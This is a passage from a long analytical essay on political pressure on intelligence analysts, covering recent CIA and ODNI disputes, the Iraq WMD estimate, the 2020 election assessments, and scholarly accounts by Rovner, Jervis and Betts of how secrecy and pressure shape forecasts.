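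*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defends the 2021 report. The report discussed supporters of two groups that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named, and its warning about women as propagandists and recruiters held up well. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had produced propaganda and recruited for the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. Stabile also questions the board's independence. Its members include Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russian interference, and Katie Miller, whose husband Stephen Miller was the White House official who requested the Venezuela memo.

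The administration has a reasonable argument that the choice of subject can be political. Former officials who defended the reports said they reflected earlier administrations' priorities, and an analyst can please a president by writing about what he cares about. But a new president can correct that by asking different questions. When the CIA retracts a report, it tells readers not to trust the findings, but its announcement identified no false statement in any of the three reports. The agency had chosen these three as examples of substantial failings, yet experienced reviewers found little wrong with them. The other 16 might be worse, but the public cannot read them.

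Ratcliffe had made a similar claim in July 2025, when he released a review of the 2016 assessment of Russian interference and said it proved that senior officials had manipulated intelligence. According to O'Neill, the review criticized a rushed process that senior leaders had controlled too closely, but it found strong adherence to professional standards and did not reject the underlying conclusion.

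An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations describes "dueling charges" of politicization. Both sides claim to be restoring objectivity, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right. A better test is whether the people ordering a correction can point to a specific error and whether they apply the same standard to papers that support them.

Another round of dismissals came in the summer of 2026. Gabbard had announced her resignation in May, and Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, became acting Director of National Intelligence in June. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that he soon removed just over 50 people from their roles. Trump had publicly asked for a smaller office, and the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also thought it had grown too large.

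In early July dozens more received termination notices. Anews' *Acting US director of national intelligence began to fire dozens* (2026) reports that, according to an official, leaders believed some of them were "deep state" and had failed to provide complete assessments. Four former senior officials said they had never known intelligence officers to withhold information from leaders, and one called the premise "absurd". Trump announced the firings himself, and Pulte's office did not respond when MeriTalk asked about them for its article *Trump*. The list of people fired does not by itself show whether they were dismissed to cut staff or to punish their analysis.

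### What CIA analysts told their ombudsman

Each year the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity, who hears complaints about bias and pressure, asks employees who work on analysis whether political influence is undermining the objectivity of their work, among other questions. Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic in July 2026 that the number who said they were concerned about this had risen "significantly" since Trump returned to office. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the passage.

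The CIA has not published the results, but several people familiar with them described them to Harris. It is unclear how many of the thousands of eligible employees took part. Because the survey is voluntary, worried employees may have been more likely to answer. If 30 percent of analysts were worried and they were twice as likely to respond as the rest, 46 percent of respondents would be worried. The survey could also understate concern, since someone afraid of losing a job might not want to put a complaint in writing. It is therefore decent evidence that concern increased, but it doesn't reliably show how widespread that concern is.

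Many respondents criticized Gabbard over the revoked clearances and the firing of the two council leaders, according to Al Jazeera's summary of Harris's article. Collins had accepted some edits to the Venezuela assessment while keeping its main judgment, so this account simplifies what happened when it describes the two leaders as having refused to change it.

Most respondents were satisfied with their direct managers and said that these managers still protected independent analysis. This makes it less likely that the complaints came from people who were simply unhappy with the agency, and suggests that the pressure they felt came from above their managers. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency was committed to independent analysis and pointed to recent successful operations. Those operations are weak evidence of whether analysts feel free to report that a mission failed, though they may show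 that the agency can support a mission well.

### Pressure from within the chain of command

Analysts can also face pressure from their own superiors. In 2015, about 50 analysts working for US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, formally complained that senior officials had changed their assessments of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. As far as Tomes could tell at the time, the pressure came from the command's intelligence leadership and not directly from policymakers. The command was fighting the Islamic State, so its officers were supervising assessments of their own campaign.

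Editing by a superior is harder to judge than an order from a political appointee, because senior analysts are supposed to correct drafts and remove unsupported claims. A supervisor distorts the assessment by repeatedly removing bad news while leaving in good news that is no better supported. An investigator has to compare many drafts to see this pattern, and 50 complainants can provide many more drafts than one can.

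The Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation. Tomes considered the investigation a sign that the safeguards were working, whether or not the charges proved true, as long as nobody punished the people who had complained. The inspector general's 2017 report did not substantiate the most serious charge, that officials had falsified intelligence, but it found that many analysts believed their leaders were trying to distort it.

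### What an inquiry can prove from documents

Open pressure often leaves records for investigators to examine. The Senate Intelligence Committee received copies of Kent's emails on May 21, 2025, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). Investigators could use the emails and successive drafts to establish what Kent asked for, what reason he gave and which sentences changed as a result. They could conclude that he tried to shape the memo for political reasons even though its main judgment stayed the same.

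The emails do not establish why Gabbard dismissed Collins more than a month later. To find out, investigators would need to read the whistleblower complaints, learn when she first considered removing him, and check whether she had kept officials whose work had similar faults but more convenient conclusions. In Kruse's case, they would need to start with any records of Hegseth's decision.

The effect on later reports is even harder to measure. An investigator can compare two drafts of the Venezuela memo, but has no drafts to compare when an analyst decides not to write one. More cautious wording after a dismissal could suggest that analysts felt pressure, though the evidence might also have become less clear. Officials whose emails have reached the Senate may also make their next request in person or only hint at it, leaving no written order.

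## Subtle pressure through questions, scrutiny and careers

A leader may not even need to hint at the answer he wants. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) quotes Paul O'Neill, President George W. Bush's first Treasury secretary: "You don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt." O'Neill thought a leader guarantees himself one-sided information once people know he has already decided and wants a justification.

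Subtle politicization changes an assessment without anyone ordering the change. In July 2025, John Ratcliffe attacked the 2016 assessment of Russian interference, complaining that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment" (Wiggins, 2025). Such an accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove, so it helps to know how an environment could change what an analyst writes.

### Questions that keep coming back

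Before the Iraq war, officials repeatedly asked analysts the same questions. Rovner's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, who said that some analysts are ambitious, and that if the Pentagon and the White House ignore their reports and keep telling them to look at something else, they start to concentrate on that. In his account, this happens without anyone asking for a false answer.

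Repeated questions can produce a welcome answer even from analysts with no ambition. Suppose a government has no link to a terrorist group, but each search of the files has a 10 percent chance of turning up a report that seems to show one. Ten independent searches have a 65 percent chance of turning up at least one such report. If the leader then stops asking, he has a report that supports him and may forget the searches that found nothing.

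Leaders still have to ask questions, and some answers deserve a second look. An essay published by Lawfare cites Mark Lowenthal's comparison of the boundary between analysts and policymakers to a semipermeable membrane. Questions and information may cross it, but policymakers may not intervene to distort the analysts' conclusions. The essay's author, who has worked on both sides, finds this boundary harder to maintain in practice than in theory.

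### Harsher review for unwelcome drafts

In the 1980s Robert Gates, a senior CIA manager who later became the agency's director, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent them back for more work. Some analysts complained. Gates said he was demanding better arguments, but they suspected that he cared more about the conclusions and would pass on only hawkish papers. Rovner uses the dispute to show why this kind of pressure is so hard to measure, since a manager might send drafts back to get either rigor or agreement.

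Uneven scrutiny shows up only when someone counts which drafts pass review. Suppose analysts write 100 drafts on a subject where the evidence is balanced, and that 50 support the leader's view and 50 contradict it. If reviewers stop 10 percent of the supporting drafts and 60 percent of the contradicting ones, 45 supporting papers and 20 contradicting ones remain, so 69 percent of what the leader reads agrees with him.

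Every sentence in those 65 papers could be true, and every rejected draft may have had a real flaw, because a determined reviewer can find one in almost anything. The skew comes from treating the two kinds of draft differently, not from strictness. If reviewers stopped 60 percent of all drafts, 20 of each kind would survive and the leader would see an even split. Extra layers of uneven review make the skew worse. If a second office applies the same uneven rates to the surviving papers, about 40 welcome papers and 8 unwelcome ones remain, so five out of six agree with the leader.

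A reviewer can also hold a paper until it no longer matters. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security repeatedly delayed a paper on Russian interference in that year's presidential election. According to ClearanceJobs, acting secretary Chad Wolf's intervention diluted the paper by making Russia's activity look no worse than Iran's or China's. The inspector general found that the department had not adequately followed its own rules for editing and releasing such papers.

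### What to study and whom to promote

Analysts may never write a draft they expect to fail. Pherson and Pherson, who write about analytic methods, consider it an egregious mistake to avoid a subject because the reader holds different views. They say the usual excuse is that the policymaker would not read the paper or would quickly dismiss it.

Leaders also influence which subjects analysts study. In a 2006 Foreign Affairs article, Paul Pillar, who was the senior US intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, called this the main way politics affected the agencies' work on Iraq. He compared the possible threats to a field of rocks. Analysts can't turn over every rock, so if leaders keep sending them back to the same few, the overall picture will be biased even when each report is accurate.

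In the early 1960s, military intelligence analysts working on Vietnam had to produce "Headway Reports", which covered signs of progress and left out bad news. George Allen, an intelligence official who worked on the war for years, thought the analysts understood that their careers depended on going along. Rovner also cites two historians who found a similar pattern in the Air Force during the Cold War. Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet strategic forces than other agencies did, which helped the Air Force argue for more missiles and bombers, and it promoted analysts who supported that case.

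Managers also have smaller rewards to give. Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman for analytic objectivity across the US intelligence agencies from 2018 to 2021, mentions assignments, travel and performance evaluations as ways an agency could influence its analysts (*Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, 2021). He adds that the agencies' surveys and evaluations show politicization to be rare, although surveys can count only the pressure that people notice and are willing to report.

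Promotions can shift an agency toward its leaders' views even if no analyst changes their mind. Suppose half the new analysts share their leaders' outlook, and those analysts are one and a half times as likely as the others to win each promotion. Among analysts promoted three times, they would outnumber the others by more than three to one. Most senior analysts would then sincerely agree with the leaders, and they could truthfully tell an investigator that no one had pressured them.

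### Why reports drift toward the boss's opinion

Even a boss who wants the truth can end up rewarding agreement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this happens when a firm judges its workers subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can investigate the number, and the harder the employee works, the more accurate the resulting estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the answer comes to his own estimate.

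This works reasonably well while the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Careful work brings the employee's answer closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to the boss's estimate. But an employee who can guess the boss's estimate can match it more easily by moving the answer toward it.

Suppose an analyst's evidence points to 100 enemy missiles, and such evidence is typically off by 10. The leader has his own guess, which is typically off by 20. The analyst infers from his questions that his guess is about 160, and her inference is typically off by 10. If her promotion depends only on agreeing with him, she should report her best prediction of his guess.

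Her evidence is a poor guide to what he thinks, because her evidence and his guess each contain their own error. She weights the two clues in inverse proportion to their squared typical errors, which are 10² + 20², or 500, for her evidence and 10², or 100, for her inference from his questions. The inference therefore gets five times the weight of the evidence, and she reports (5 × 160 + 100) ÷ 6, which is 150.

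An analyst who only wanted to be right would report 110. She would give some weight to the leader's opinion, since he may know something, but five times as much to her own evidence.

The leader's own estimate is now 160, and the analyst's report puts the figure at 150. If he believes the report is independent and twice as accurate as his own guess, he will settle on about 152. If the analyst had just given him her evidence, he should have settled on 112. His estimate is too high because he has counted his own opinion twice, much as Israel's leaders counted Zeira's forecast twice in 1973.

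Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay entirely, which keeps workers honest but removes one way of making them work hard. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly argue that firms respond to favoritism by linking pay less closely to performance and relying on bureaucratic rules. Checking supervisors' decisions directly is difficult, partly because it can create yes men.

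The model fits intelligence work in one important way, because the truth about a foreign weapons program may stay hidden for years. But it leaves out a good deal, including analysts' professional pride and their desire for colleagues' respect. The State Department's analysts dissented on Iraq when agreeing would have been easier. Prendergast's result gives the direction of the drift, but its size varies with how much an analyst's career depends on one superior's opinion and how easily the analyst can guess it. In the missile example, the drift disappears if the leader keeps his opinion to himself, because the analyst's best prediction of his guess is then her own honest estimate, but a leader can't do that once he has announced his conclusion on television.

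### When leaders need the agencies to agree

Rovner uses what he calls the oversell model to explain why leaders would risk a scandal to change an intelligence assessment they could legally ignore. Leaders defending a contested policy want to show that the whole national security establishment supports it. Intelligence agencies are especially useful allies because the public assumes they know things nobody else does. But their estimates are full of doubts and dissents, which are little use in winning an argument, so leaders have a motive to get the doubts removed.

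In Rovner's model, politicization requires two conditions. A leader must have publicly committed to a position, which makes backing down politically damaging. He must also face what Rovner calls a critical constituency, a domestic group that can damage the policy or his career, such as voters, the legislature or his own party. If both the commitment and the opposition are strong, Rovner expects open pressure. If either is weaker, he expects subtle pressure.

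Rovner tests this on six cases in three pairs and compares it with other explanations. One is that politicization happens when intelligence chiefs are personally close to leaders. Another is that it happens when agencies are too close to the policymaking process, and a third is that it happens when agencies depend on leaders for money or protection.

His first pair comes from the Vietnam War. In 1964 the office that wrote national estimates challenged the domino theory, the belief that a communist victory in Vietnam would topple neighboring governments. President Lyndon Johnson's administration barely reacted. It had avoided a firm commitment, and only 37 percent of Americans were giving Vietnam more than passing attention, according to a Gallup poll early that year. In 1967 the CIA argued that the enemy force was much larger than the military had estimated. By then Johnson had committed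 himself to wearing the enemy down, and he faced an antiwar movement and a restless Congress. The White House forced the CIA to accept the military's lower number.

Personal closeness could also explain that change. John McCone, who ran the CIA in 1964, had a cold relationship with Johnson, while Richard Helms, who ran it in 1967, regularly attended high-level policy discussions. Rovner says his model better explains the timing and form of the pressure.

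Closeness explains the next pair of cases, on Soviet nuclear forces, less well. In 1969 Richard Nixon's administration pressed for a more alarming view of a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, even though Nixon had reasons to ignore the CIA's estimates: he distrusted the agency, disliked Helms and thought he could do his own analysis. Gerald Ford at first supported détente, an easing of tensions with Moscow, and refused to let hardliners challenge the agencies' estimates. In early 1976 he dropped détente under pressure from the right wing of his party, and in May he authorized Team B, a group of outside hardliners, to write a competing assessment. Because Ford's political position had changed, this is some of Rovner's best evidence. But cases like Team B are hard to judge, since inviting critics to test an estimate is normally good practice.

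The third pair compares the United States and Britain before the Iraq war. The Bush administration was strongly committed to confronting Iraq by mid-2002 but faced little opposition at home. Tony Blair's government faced strong opposition but made no firm commitment to military action until shortly before the war. Rovner therefore expected a mixture of subtle and open pressure in both countries, with the pressure strongest when commitment and opposition coincided. He found that leaders in both countries pushed for unambiguous, worst-case estimates. Explanations based on how agencies are organized would predict a clear difference between the two, because British agencies worked closer to policymakers than American ones did, and American agencies needed more political protection after September 11.

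Rovner concludes that domestic politics explains the six cases better than personalities or organization do. However, he counts five of the six as politicization and only 1964 as a case where it didn't happen. The comparisons therefore give some support to his claim that both conditions are necessary, but we can learn little from them about how often leaders in the same position leave the analysts alone.

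### The dispute over pressure on the Iraq analysts

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2005, and the analysts it interviewed all said that political pressure had never made them change a judgment. But the commission added that the analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism.

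Pillar and Rovner reply that the inquiries looked for direct pressure and so could not have found subtle pressure. According to Pillar, investigators essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. He adds that few analysts would admit to bending an assessment for political reasons, because that is more shameful than an ordinary mistake. In the example of the 100 drafts, investigators could interview every analyst who wrote one of the 65 surviving papers without finding anyone who had changed a judgment. To detect the pressure, they would have to look at the 35 rejected drafts, 30 of which were unwelcome.

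Some estimates did change in ways that new evidence does not explain. Rovner writes in his Foreign Policy Research Institute essay that no estimate before October 2002 had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The October estimate gave a range of 100 to 500 tons, with the upper limit based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later admitted that papers for policymakers were less cautious than the agency's internal documents. When inspectors returned to Iraq and found no large stockpiles, neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their assumptions.

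Rovner also reports that the CIA's European division chief, Tyler Drumheller, tried to follow up information from Iraq's foreign minister, who was saying through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological facilities. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters to discuss it, an official refused and told him, "It's time you learn it's not about intelligence anymore." If the account is accurate, that was fairly open pressure, but by Rovner's standard an isolated complaint is not enough to establish politicization.

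The clearest testimony about career pressure comes from analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center. They told the WMD Commission that managers had forced them out of the center after they pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's biological and chemical weapons. Their colleagues could see that pressing for a reassessment was risky, even if nobody ordered them not to. But this happened after the invasion, too late to have affected the October estimate, and the pressure came from within the CIA.

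There is also good evidence against pressure as the main cause. WINPAC's analysts trusted Curveball well before the summer of 2002, and the CIA's argument about the aluminum tubes began in 2001. The Energy and State Departments were able to record their dissents. Rovner himself notes that the CIA's language may have become more ominous after 2001 because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and analysts had to guess what Saddam Hussein was doing from his past behavior.

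For Rovner, the best evidence in such disputes is a document showing that policymakers pressed for a particular finding. Without one, he requires three other signs: several sources who support the accusation, a sudden departure from normal methods, and an effort to hide uncertainty. The public white paper on Iraq clearly hid uncertainty. The agencies also skipped the usual outside review of the classified estimate, but they had a deadline of a few weeks. The accusation has some support from former officials, but the analysts who spoke to the inquiries denied it. By these tests, the case is strong for the public documents and weaker for the classified estimate.

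The inquiries were therefore probably right that nobody had to force the analysts to believe Iraq had the weapons. But Pillar and Rovner argue persuasively that pressure affected how confidently the analysts stated that belief. When analysts expect a war, they can leave out a "probably" without feeling dishonest, and managers who share that expectation have little reason to reopen a settled question.

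In Britain, a 2004 review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reached a similarly divided verdict. It found no deliberate distortion, and no sign that policy concerns had skewed the national assessments written by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). But it said the wording of the government's public dossier may have made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was. Butler also recommended that the JIC's chair be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last job. He had not found that ambition distorted the Iraq assessments, but he evidently took the risk seriously.

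John Chilcot's much longer inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but concluded that the dossier presented its judgments with more certainty than the intelligence justified. The JIC had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so there was no JIC assessment of it for an official to suppress.

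### Analysts' own views and the 2020 election

Analysts can also slant an assessment against their leaders' wishes. During 2020, analysts complained that managers and political appointees were distorting intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in the American election. According to Zulauf, they had first asked their own managers for help, but almost none of them received it. Ombudsmen from three agencies then brought the complaints to him. He interviewed analysts and senior officials, compared public statements with the written record, and reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on January 6, 2021.

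Zulauf found pressure from above. The talking points that officials prepared in March 2020 for a briefing on election threats misrepresented the agencies' views, and he could not find anyone who admitted writing them. Richard Grenell, then acting Director of National Intelligence, held up a National Intelligence Council memo for weeks, and its editing appeared to be politically motivated. Ratcliffe, his successor, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment although he knew that analysts disagreed. Ratcliffe told Zulauf that his own conclusions were right, based on the intelligence he saw.

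Zulauf also found distortion by analysts themselves. Those who worked on China seemed reluctant to describe Chinese activity as improper influence, or to have their work brought forward at all, because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies and did not want to help justify them. He thought this broke the rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. Part of the problem was more innocent, because the Russia and China specialists used the words "influence" and "interference" differently, so similar acts could look more serious when Russia committed them.

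In October 2020 two senior analysts wrote a memo with a different view of China's activities. CIA managers pressed other officers to withdraw their support for it. Some were on loan from the CIA and would have to return there, so those managers might later control their assignments and evaluations. The memo still came out, which Zulauf credited to the National Intelligence Council and the Director's office.

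Zulauf also asked a standards team to review the papers published between January and October 2020. The team found no politicization in the finished texts, but his own inquiry found it in the delays, edits and private pressure behind them. This supports Pillar's complaint about the Iraq inquiries and shows that an investigator can find subtle pressure by examining how people handled the drafts. Zulauf's evidence had gaps, since he did not interview Grenell, who no longer worked in the Director's office.

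Each side emphasized the findings that suited it. The Washington Times (2021) quotes Ratcliffe's complaint about "undue pressure being brought to bear on analysts who offered an alternative view" on China. The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence* blames Grenell and Ratcliffe for distorting the analysis, and says Ratcliffe played up China on little evidence to make Russia's campaign look less important. Zulauf had concluded that both kinds of politicization took place.

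The China analysts' reluctance does not show that their conclusion was wrong. In July 2026 the government declassified more intelligence about China and the 2020 election. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* that the new material added detail about China's collection of American voter data but did not change the agencies' rejection of Trump's claims about the election.

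Zulauf faced career pressure himself, because his findings concerned the officials he worked for. He told Ratcliffe in person that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law on analytic standards. He brought a signed resignation letter to the meeting in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe sent the report to Congress unchanged.

Rovner describes a loop of distrust in which leaders who fear sabotage look for the "right" answer, and analysts take this as manipulation and become more hostile. Nixon blamed the CIA for his defeat in the 1960 election, and by the time he became president, some of its analysts did little to hide their contempt for him. In 2020, analysts also remembered Iraq, and Zulauf thought some of them may have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight to keep leaders from misusing their work.

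## How much secrecy and pressure explain

Secrecy or pressure can be present in a failed assessment without having caused the failure. Analysts may have reached the wrong answer because it was the most reasonable one given their evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis makes this argument about Iraq in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He had earlier studied for the CIA why its analysts did not foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran.

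### Jervis on the Iraq estimate

Jervis accepts that the analysts made real mistakes, but he thinks that without those mistakes they would still have judged that Saddam Hussein probably had active weapons programs, only with much less certainty. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit, and says the agencies wrote as if it would support a criminal conviction.

Jervis thinks the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction rested mainly on its plausibility. Saddam had used poison gas, had money and skilled technicians, and was obstructing inspectors for no other apparent reason. Analysts read ambiguous reports in that light, often without noticing. If Americans had overheard Canadian officers ordering a base to remove all traces of chemical weapons, they would have drawn a different conclusion, and Jervis thinks they would have been right to. The skeptics reasoned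 the same way. State Department analysts doubted the Niger uranium deal because they thought Iraq would not risk a purchase it was bound to be caught making.

The truth was also strange. Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. His scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared what he would do if he found out. Before the war, nobody proposed an explanation close to this, not even the war's opponents or analysts in the Arab world.

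Jervis thinks the analysts' main mistake was failing to make clear to readers how much they relied on plausibility, though he does not fault the reliance itself. They failed partly because they did not understand their own thinking. They also did not ask what the evidence should look like if Iraq had no weapons. Because they assumed that Iraq was hiding things, they took each search that found nothing as a sign that Iraq hid them well. They gave little weight to the fact that Iraq was not buying the other parts a centrifuge needs, or that Iraqi scientists they reached around the world reported no programs. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis can't explain why the agencies paid him so little attention.

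Some invented numbers show how much this could have mattered. Suppose Saddam's record alone justified an 80 percent chance of active programs, or odds of 4 to 1, and that the searches before October 2002 had a 60 percent chance of missing a real program. Because those searches found nothing, the odds should have fallen to 2.4 to 1, or 71 percent, which still justifies "probably". Suppose also that the UN inspectors who returned that November had a 40 percent chance of missing a real program. When they too found nothing, the chance of active programs should have fallen to about 49 percent. So Jervis's argument is stronger for the October estimate than for the eve of the invasion in March.

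Jervis partly agrees. He says perhaps the best evidence of politicization is that the agencies reassessed nothing after the inspectors found no weapons at a supposed biological site and saw the aluminum tubes being made into rockets. The inspectors had followed up only about half of Britain's leads, so their results were inconclusive, but Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking hard once they understood that the war was coming. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball in Powell's speech, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

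Rovner puts the change earlier, arguing in his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that analysts were candid about the limits of their information until mid-2002, and that estimates then hardened under pressure. Jervis replies that much of the change since the Clinton years followed new but mistaken reports from the field. His explanation fits the mobile laboratories and the tubes, but not the 500-ton upper limit on the chemical stockpile, which was not based on a new report. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Jervis also thinks the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty.

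### Services with no war to justify

As far as Jervis could tell, every foreign intelligence service believed that Iraq had active programs, even in countries whose governments opposed the war. Those services had no reason to please the White House, so the belief did not require pressure from Washington.

The intelligence services swapped reports, so their agreement that Iraq had weapons doesn't show that the evidence was good. Curveball's reports, for example, came from Germany, which opposed the invasion. The agreement also doesn't show that American analysts would have been as confident without pressure. A service that only suspected Iraq had weapons counts as agreeing with one that declared it with high confidence, and Jervis notes that other services were perhaps less sure than the American ones.

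The Bush administration pressed the agencies at least as hard to find a working alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda as it did on weapons. It asked repeatedly and set up a Pentagon unit to look for one. The agencies reported contacts but denied that there was credible evidence of collaboration. They found such an alliance implausible, and the pressure did not change their judgment. On weapons, the analysts already leaned toward the conclusion the administration wanted, and they left out doubts. One case can't establish a rule, but this one suggests that pressure more easily leads analysts to overstate what they already believe than to adopt a new belief.

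Jervis's study of Iran in 1978 supports the same conclusion. If American support for the Shah had biased the analysis, the State Department's intelligence bureau should have been the most confident in him, because it was closest to the policy. But it had more doubts than the CIA's analysts did. Reporters with no stake in the Shah's survival should also have been much gloomier than officials, but they weren't. Jervis could not rule out a subtler influence, because the analysts mostly agreed with the policy.

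### Betts on cures that cause new errors

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that many sources of intelligence error are dilemmas no reform can remove. In his view, the worst failures come less from analysts who miss facts than from leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He found that the usual proposals, such as worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, merging agencies, and rewarding or punishing analysts, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. For instance, a rule to assume the worst would have helped Israel in 1973 but made the Iraq estimate even more wrong.

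The years before the Iraq estimate fit his argument well. After the 1991 war, the agencies learned that they had badly underestimated Saddam's programs, and Jervis thinks they became determined not to do so again. In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld criticized them for assuming that countries could not adapt parts bought for other purposes. Analysts accepted that criticism and later mistook a shipment of rocket tubes for centrifuge rotors. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes this as the crudest kind of learning, in which an agency tries only to avoid its last mistake.

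Suppose a service catches 80 percent of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet periods. After a disaster, it lowers its threshold to catch 95 percent. If the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve in both dangerous and quiet periods, false alarms will rise to about 48 percent. The service needs evidence or methods that better distinguish dangerous periods from quiet ones to catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers think agencies can make this distinction better by scoring their forecasts and testing their methods.

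Betts argues persuasively that some failures will always happen, but that does not make any particular failure inevitable. Someone could have told Israel's leaders that the listening devices were off. Telling them would have taken almost no effort, and it's hard to see what new error it would have caused.

### What open files or no pressure would have changed

One way to judge how much secrecy and pressure each explain is to imagine the three cases without one or the other. In the first scenario, everyone with a plausible need could have read the relevant files. In the second, the files stayed closed, but nobody had anything to gain or lose from a particular answer.

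Sharing files more widely would have made the most difference before September 11. The FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing could have learned in January 2001 that Mihdhar had met one of its suspected organizers and held an American visa. Unlike most of the 50 or 60 people who had read the CIA's cables, they had a reason to look for him. They might have found Hazmi through the San Diego telephone directory. It is much less certain that finding the two men would have stopped the plot, because al-Qaeda could have replaced them or postponed the attack.

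Jervis warns against assuming that the clues would have stood out. If the terrorists had used trucks carrying chemicals, he writes, people would now be asking why nobody noticed the Arabs enrolled in truck-driving schools. His point applies well to the Phoenix memo but less well to Mihdhar, whom the CIA had already singled out and followed to Malaysia.

Removing political pressure would have changed little, since no leader is known to have wanted the agencies to play down al-Qaeda. Critics say the White House ignored warnings, but that would be neglect rather than pressure, and it would not have changed the assessments. Fear for their careers kept FBI agents from sharing information but did not push them toward a particular conclusion about the threat.

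In Israel, the most important fact was that the devices were off. If Elazar and Dayan had known this, they would not have been falsely reassured and could have ordered Zeira to switch them on. They might still have waited. Betts's point about leaders applies here, because Meir heard King Hussein's warning in person and did not mobilize. The United States was also surprised, although Zeira had no power over its analysts. Jervis thinks both countries misread Sadat's limited aims. But American analysts may have relied on Israel's judgment, so their failure does not clearly show that the Concept alone would have been enough to cause the surprise.

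Little evidence suggests that Israel's political leaders demanded a forecast of no war, unless Raz is right about Dayan. Witnesses described Zeira and his officers putting pressure on subordinates who disagreed. Without that pressure, more dissent might have reached Elazar, but most analysts sincerely expected no war.

For Iraq, open files would have weakened the biological weapons case the most. Analysts across the government would have seen the doubts about Curveball and how much of the reporting came from him. Jervis thinks that if Curveball had never appeared, the agencies would have said Iraq was pursuing the ability to make biological weapons, but would have said little about the size of the program or any stockpile. On the aluminum tubes, the Army's rocket experts could have checked the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The Energy Department's analysts, who never received a CIA cable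 discrediting the Niger reports because of a technical failure, might also have dropped those reports.

Less secrecy would also have let analysts examine one more source. While officials were drafting the October estimate, the most senior of them were receiving reports, apparently from Iraq's foreign minister, that they considered too sensitive to share with the working analysts. They took these reports as powerful confirmation of the case against Iraq, but Drumheller understood the same man to be denying part of it. Accounts still differ on what the minister said, and analysts who knew Iraq's programs never got to compare his words with the rest of the evidence.

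Secrecy also made pressure more effective. A senior military intelligence official recalled that it was hard to argue with Vice President Dick Cheney's certainty because, with so much compartmentalization, someone that senior had probably "seen stuff you haven't". An analyst could have checked this if the files had been open. Without pressure, the estimate would probably have kept more of its caveats, and someone might have reopened the question when the inspectors found nothing.

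Jervis doubts that better intelligence would have stopped Bush from invading Iraq once he had begun moving toward war, though it might have cost him the support of Powell and many Democrats. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that Bush did not read all of it at the time.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

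All three cases are in this account because they went wrong. Suppose an intelligence service writes 200 assessments, 160 based on tightly held sources and 40 on open ones, and 10 percent of each kind turn out wrong. Sixteen of the 20 failures will involve tightly held sources. Someone who studies only the failures will find secrecy in 80 percent of them and may blame it, although assessments based on open sources failed at the same rate.

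To find out whether secrecy or pressure raises the error rate, a researcher has to study successes as well as failures. Jervis suspects, for example, that successful assessments show as much agreement among analysts as failed ones, because people often agree for good reasons. But successes are hard to collect because agencies have less reason to publish them, and some look like false alarms, as when a warning leads a country to mobilize and the enemy then calls off the attack.

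Most agencies do not track their own accuracy. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports that many people in American intelligence resisted scientific measurement of accuracy and preferred reviews by critics. A Canadian unit did keep the records needed to measure accuracy.

### How accurate Canadian analysts were

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts worked on the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior Canadian officials. In internal drafts, they gave most of their forecasts a probability, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two outside experts determined what had happened. Of the 1,943 forecasts with a probability, 1,562 had a clear outcome, and the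 study used 1,514 of them.

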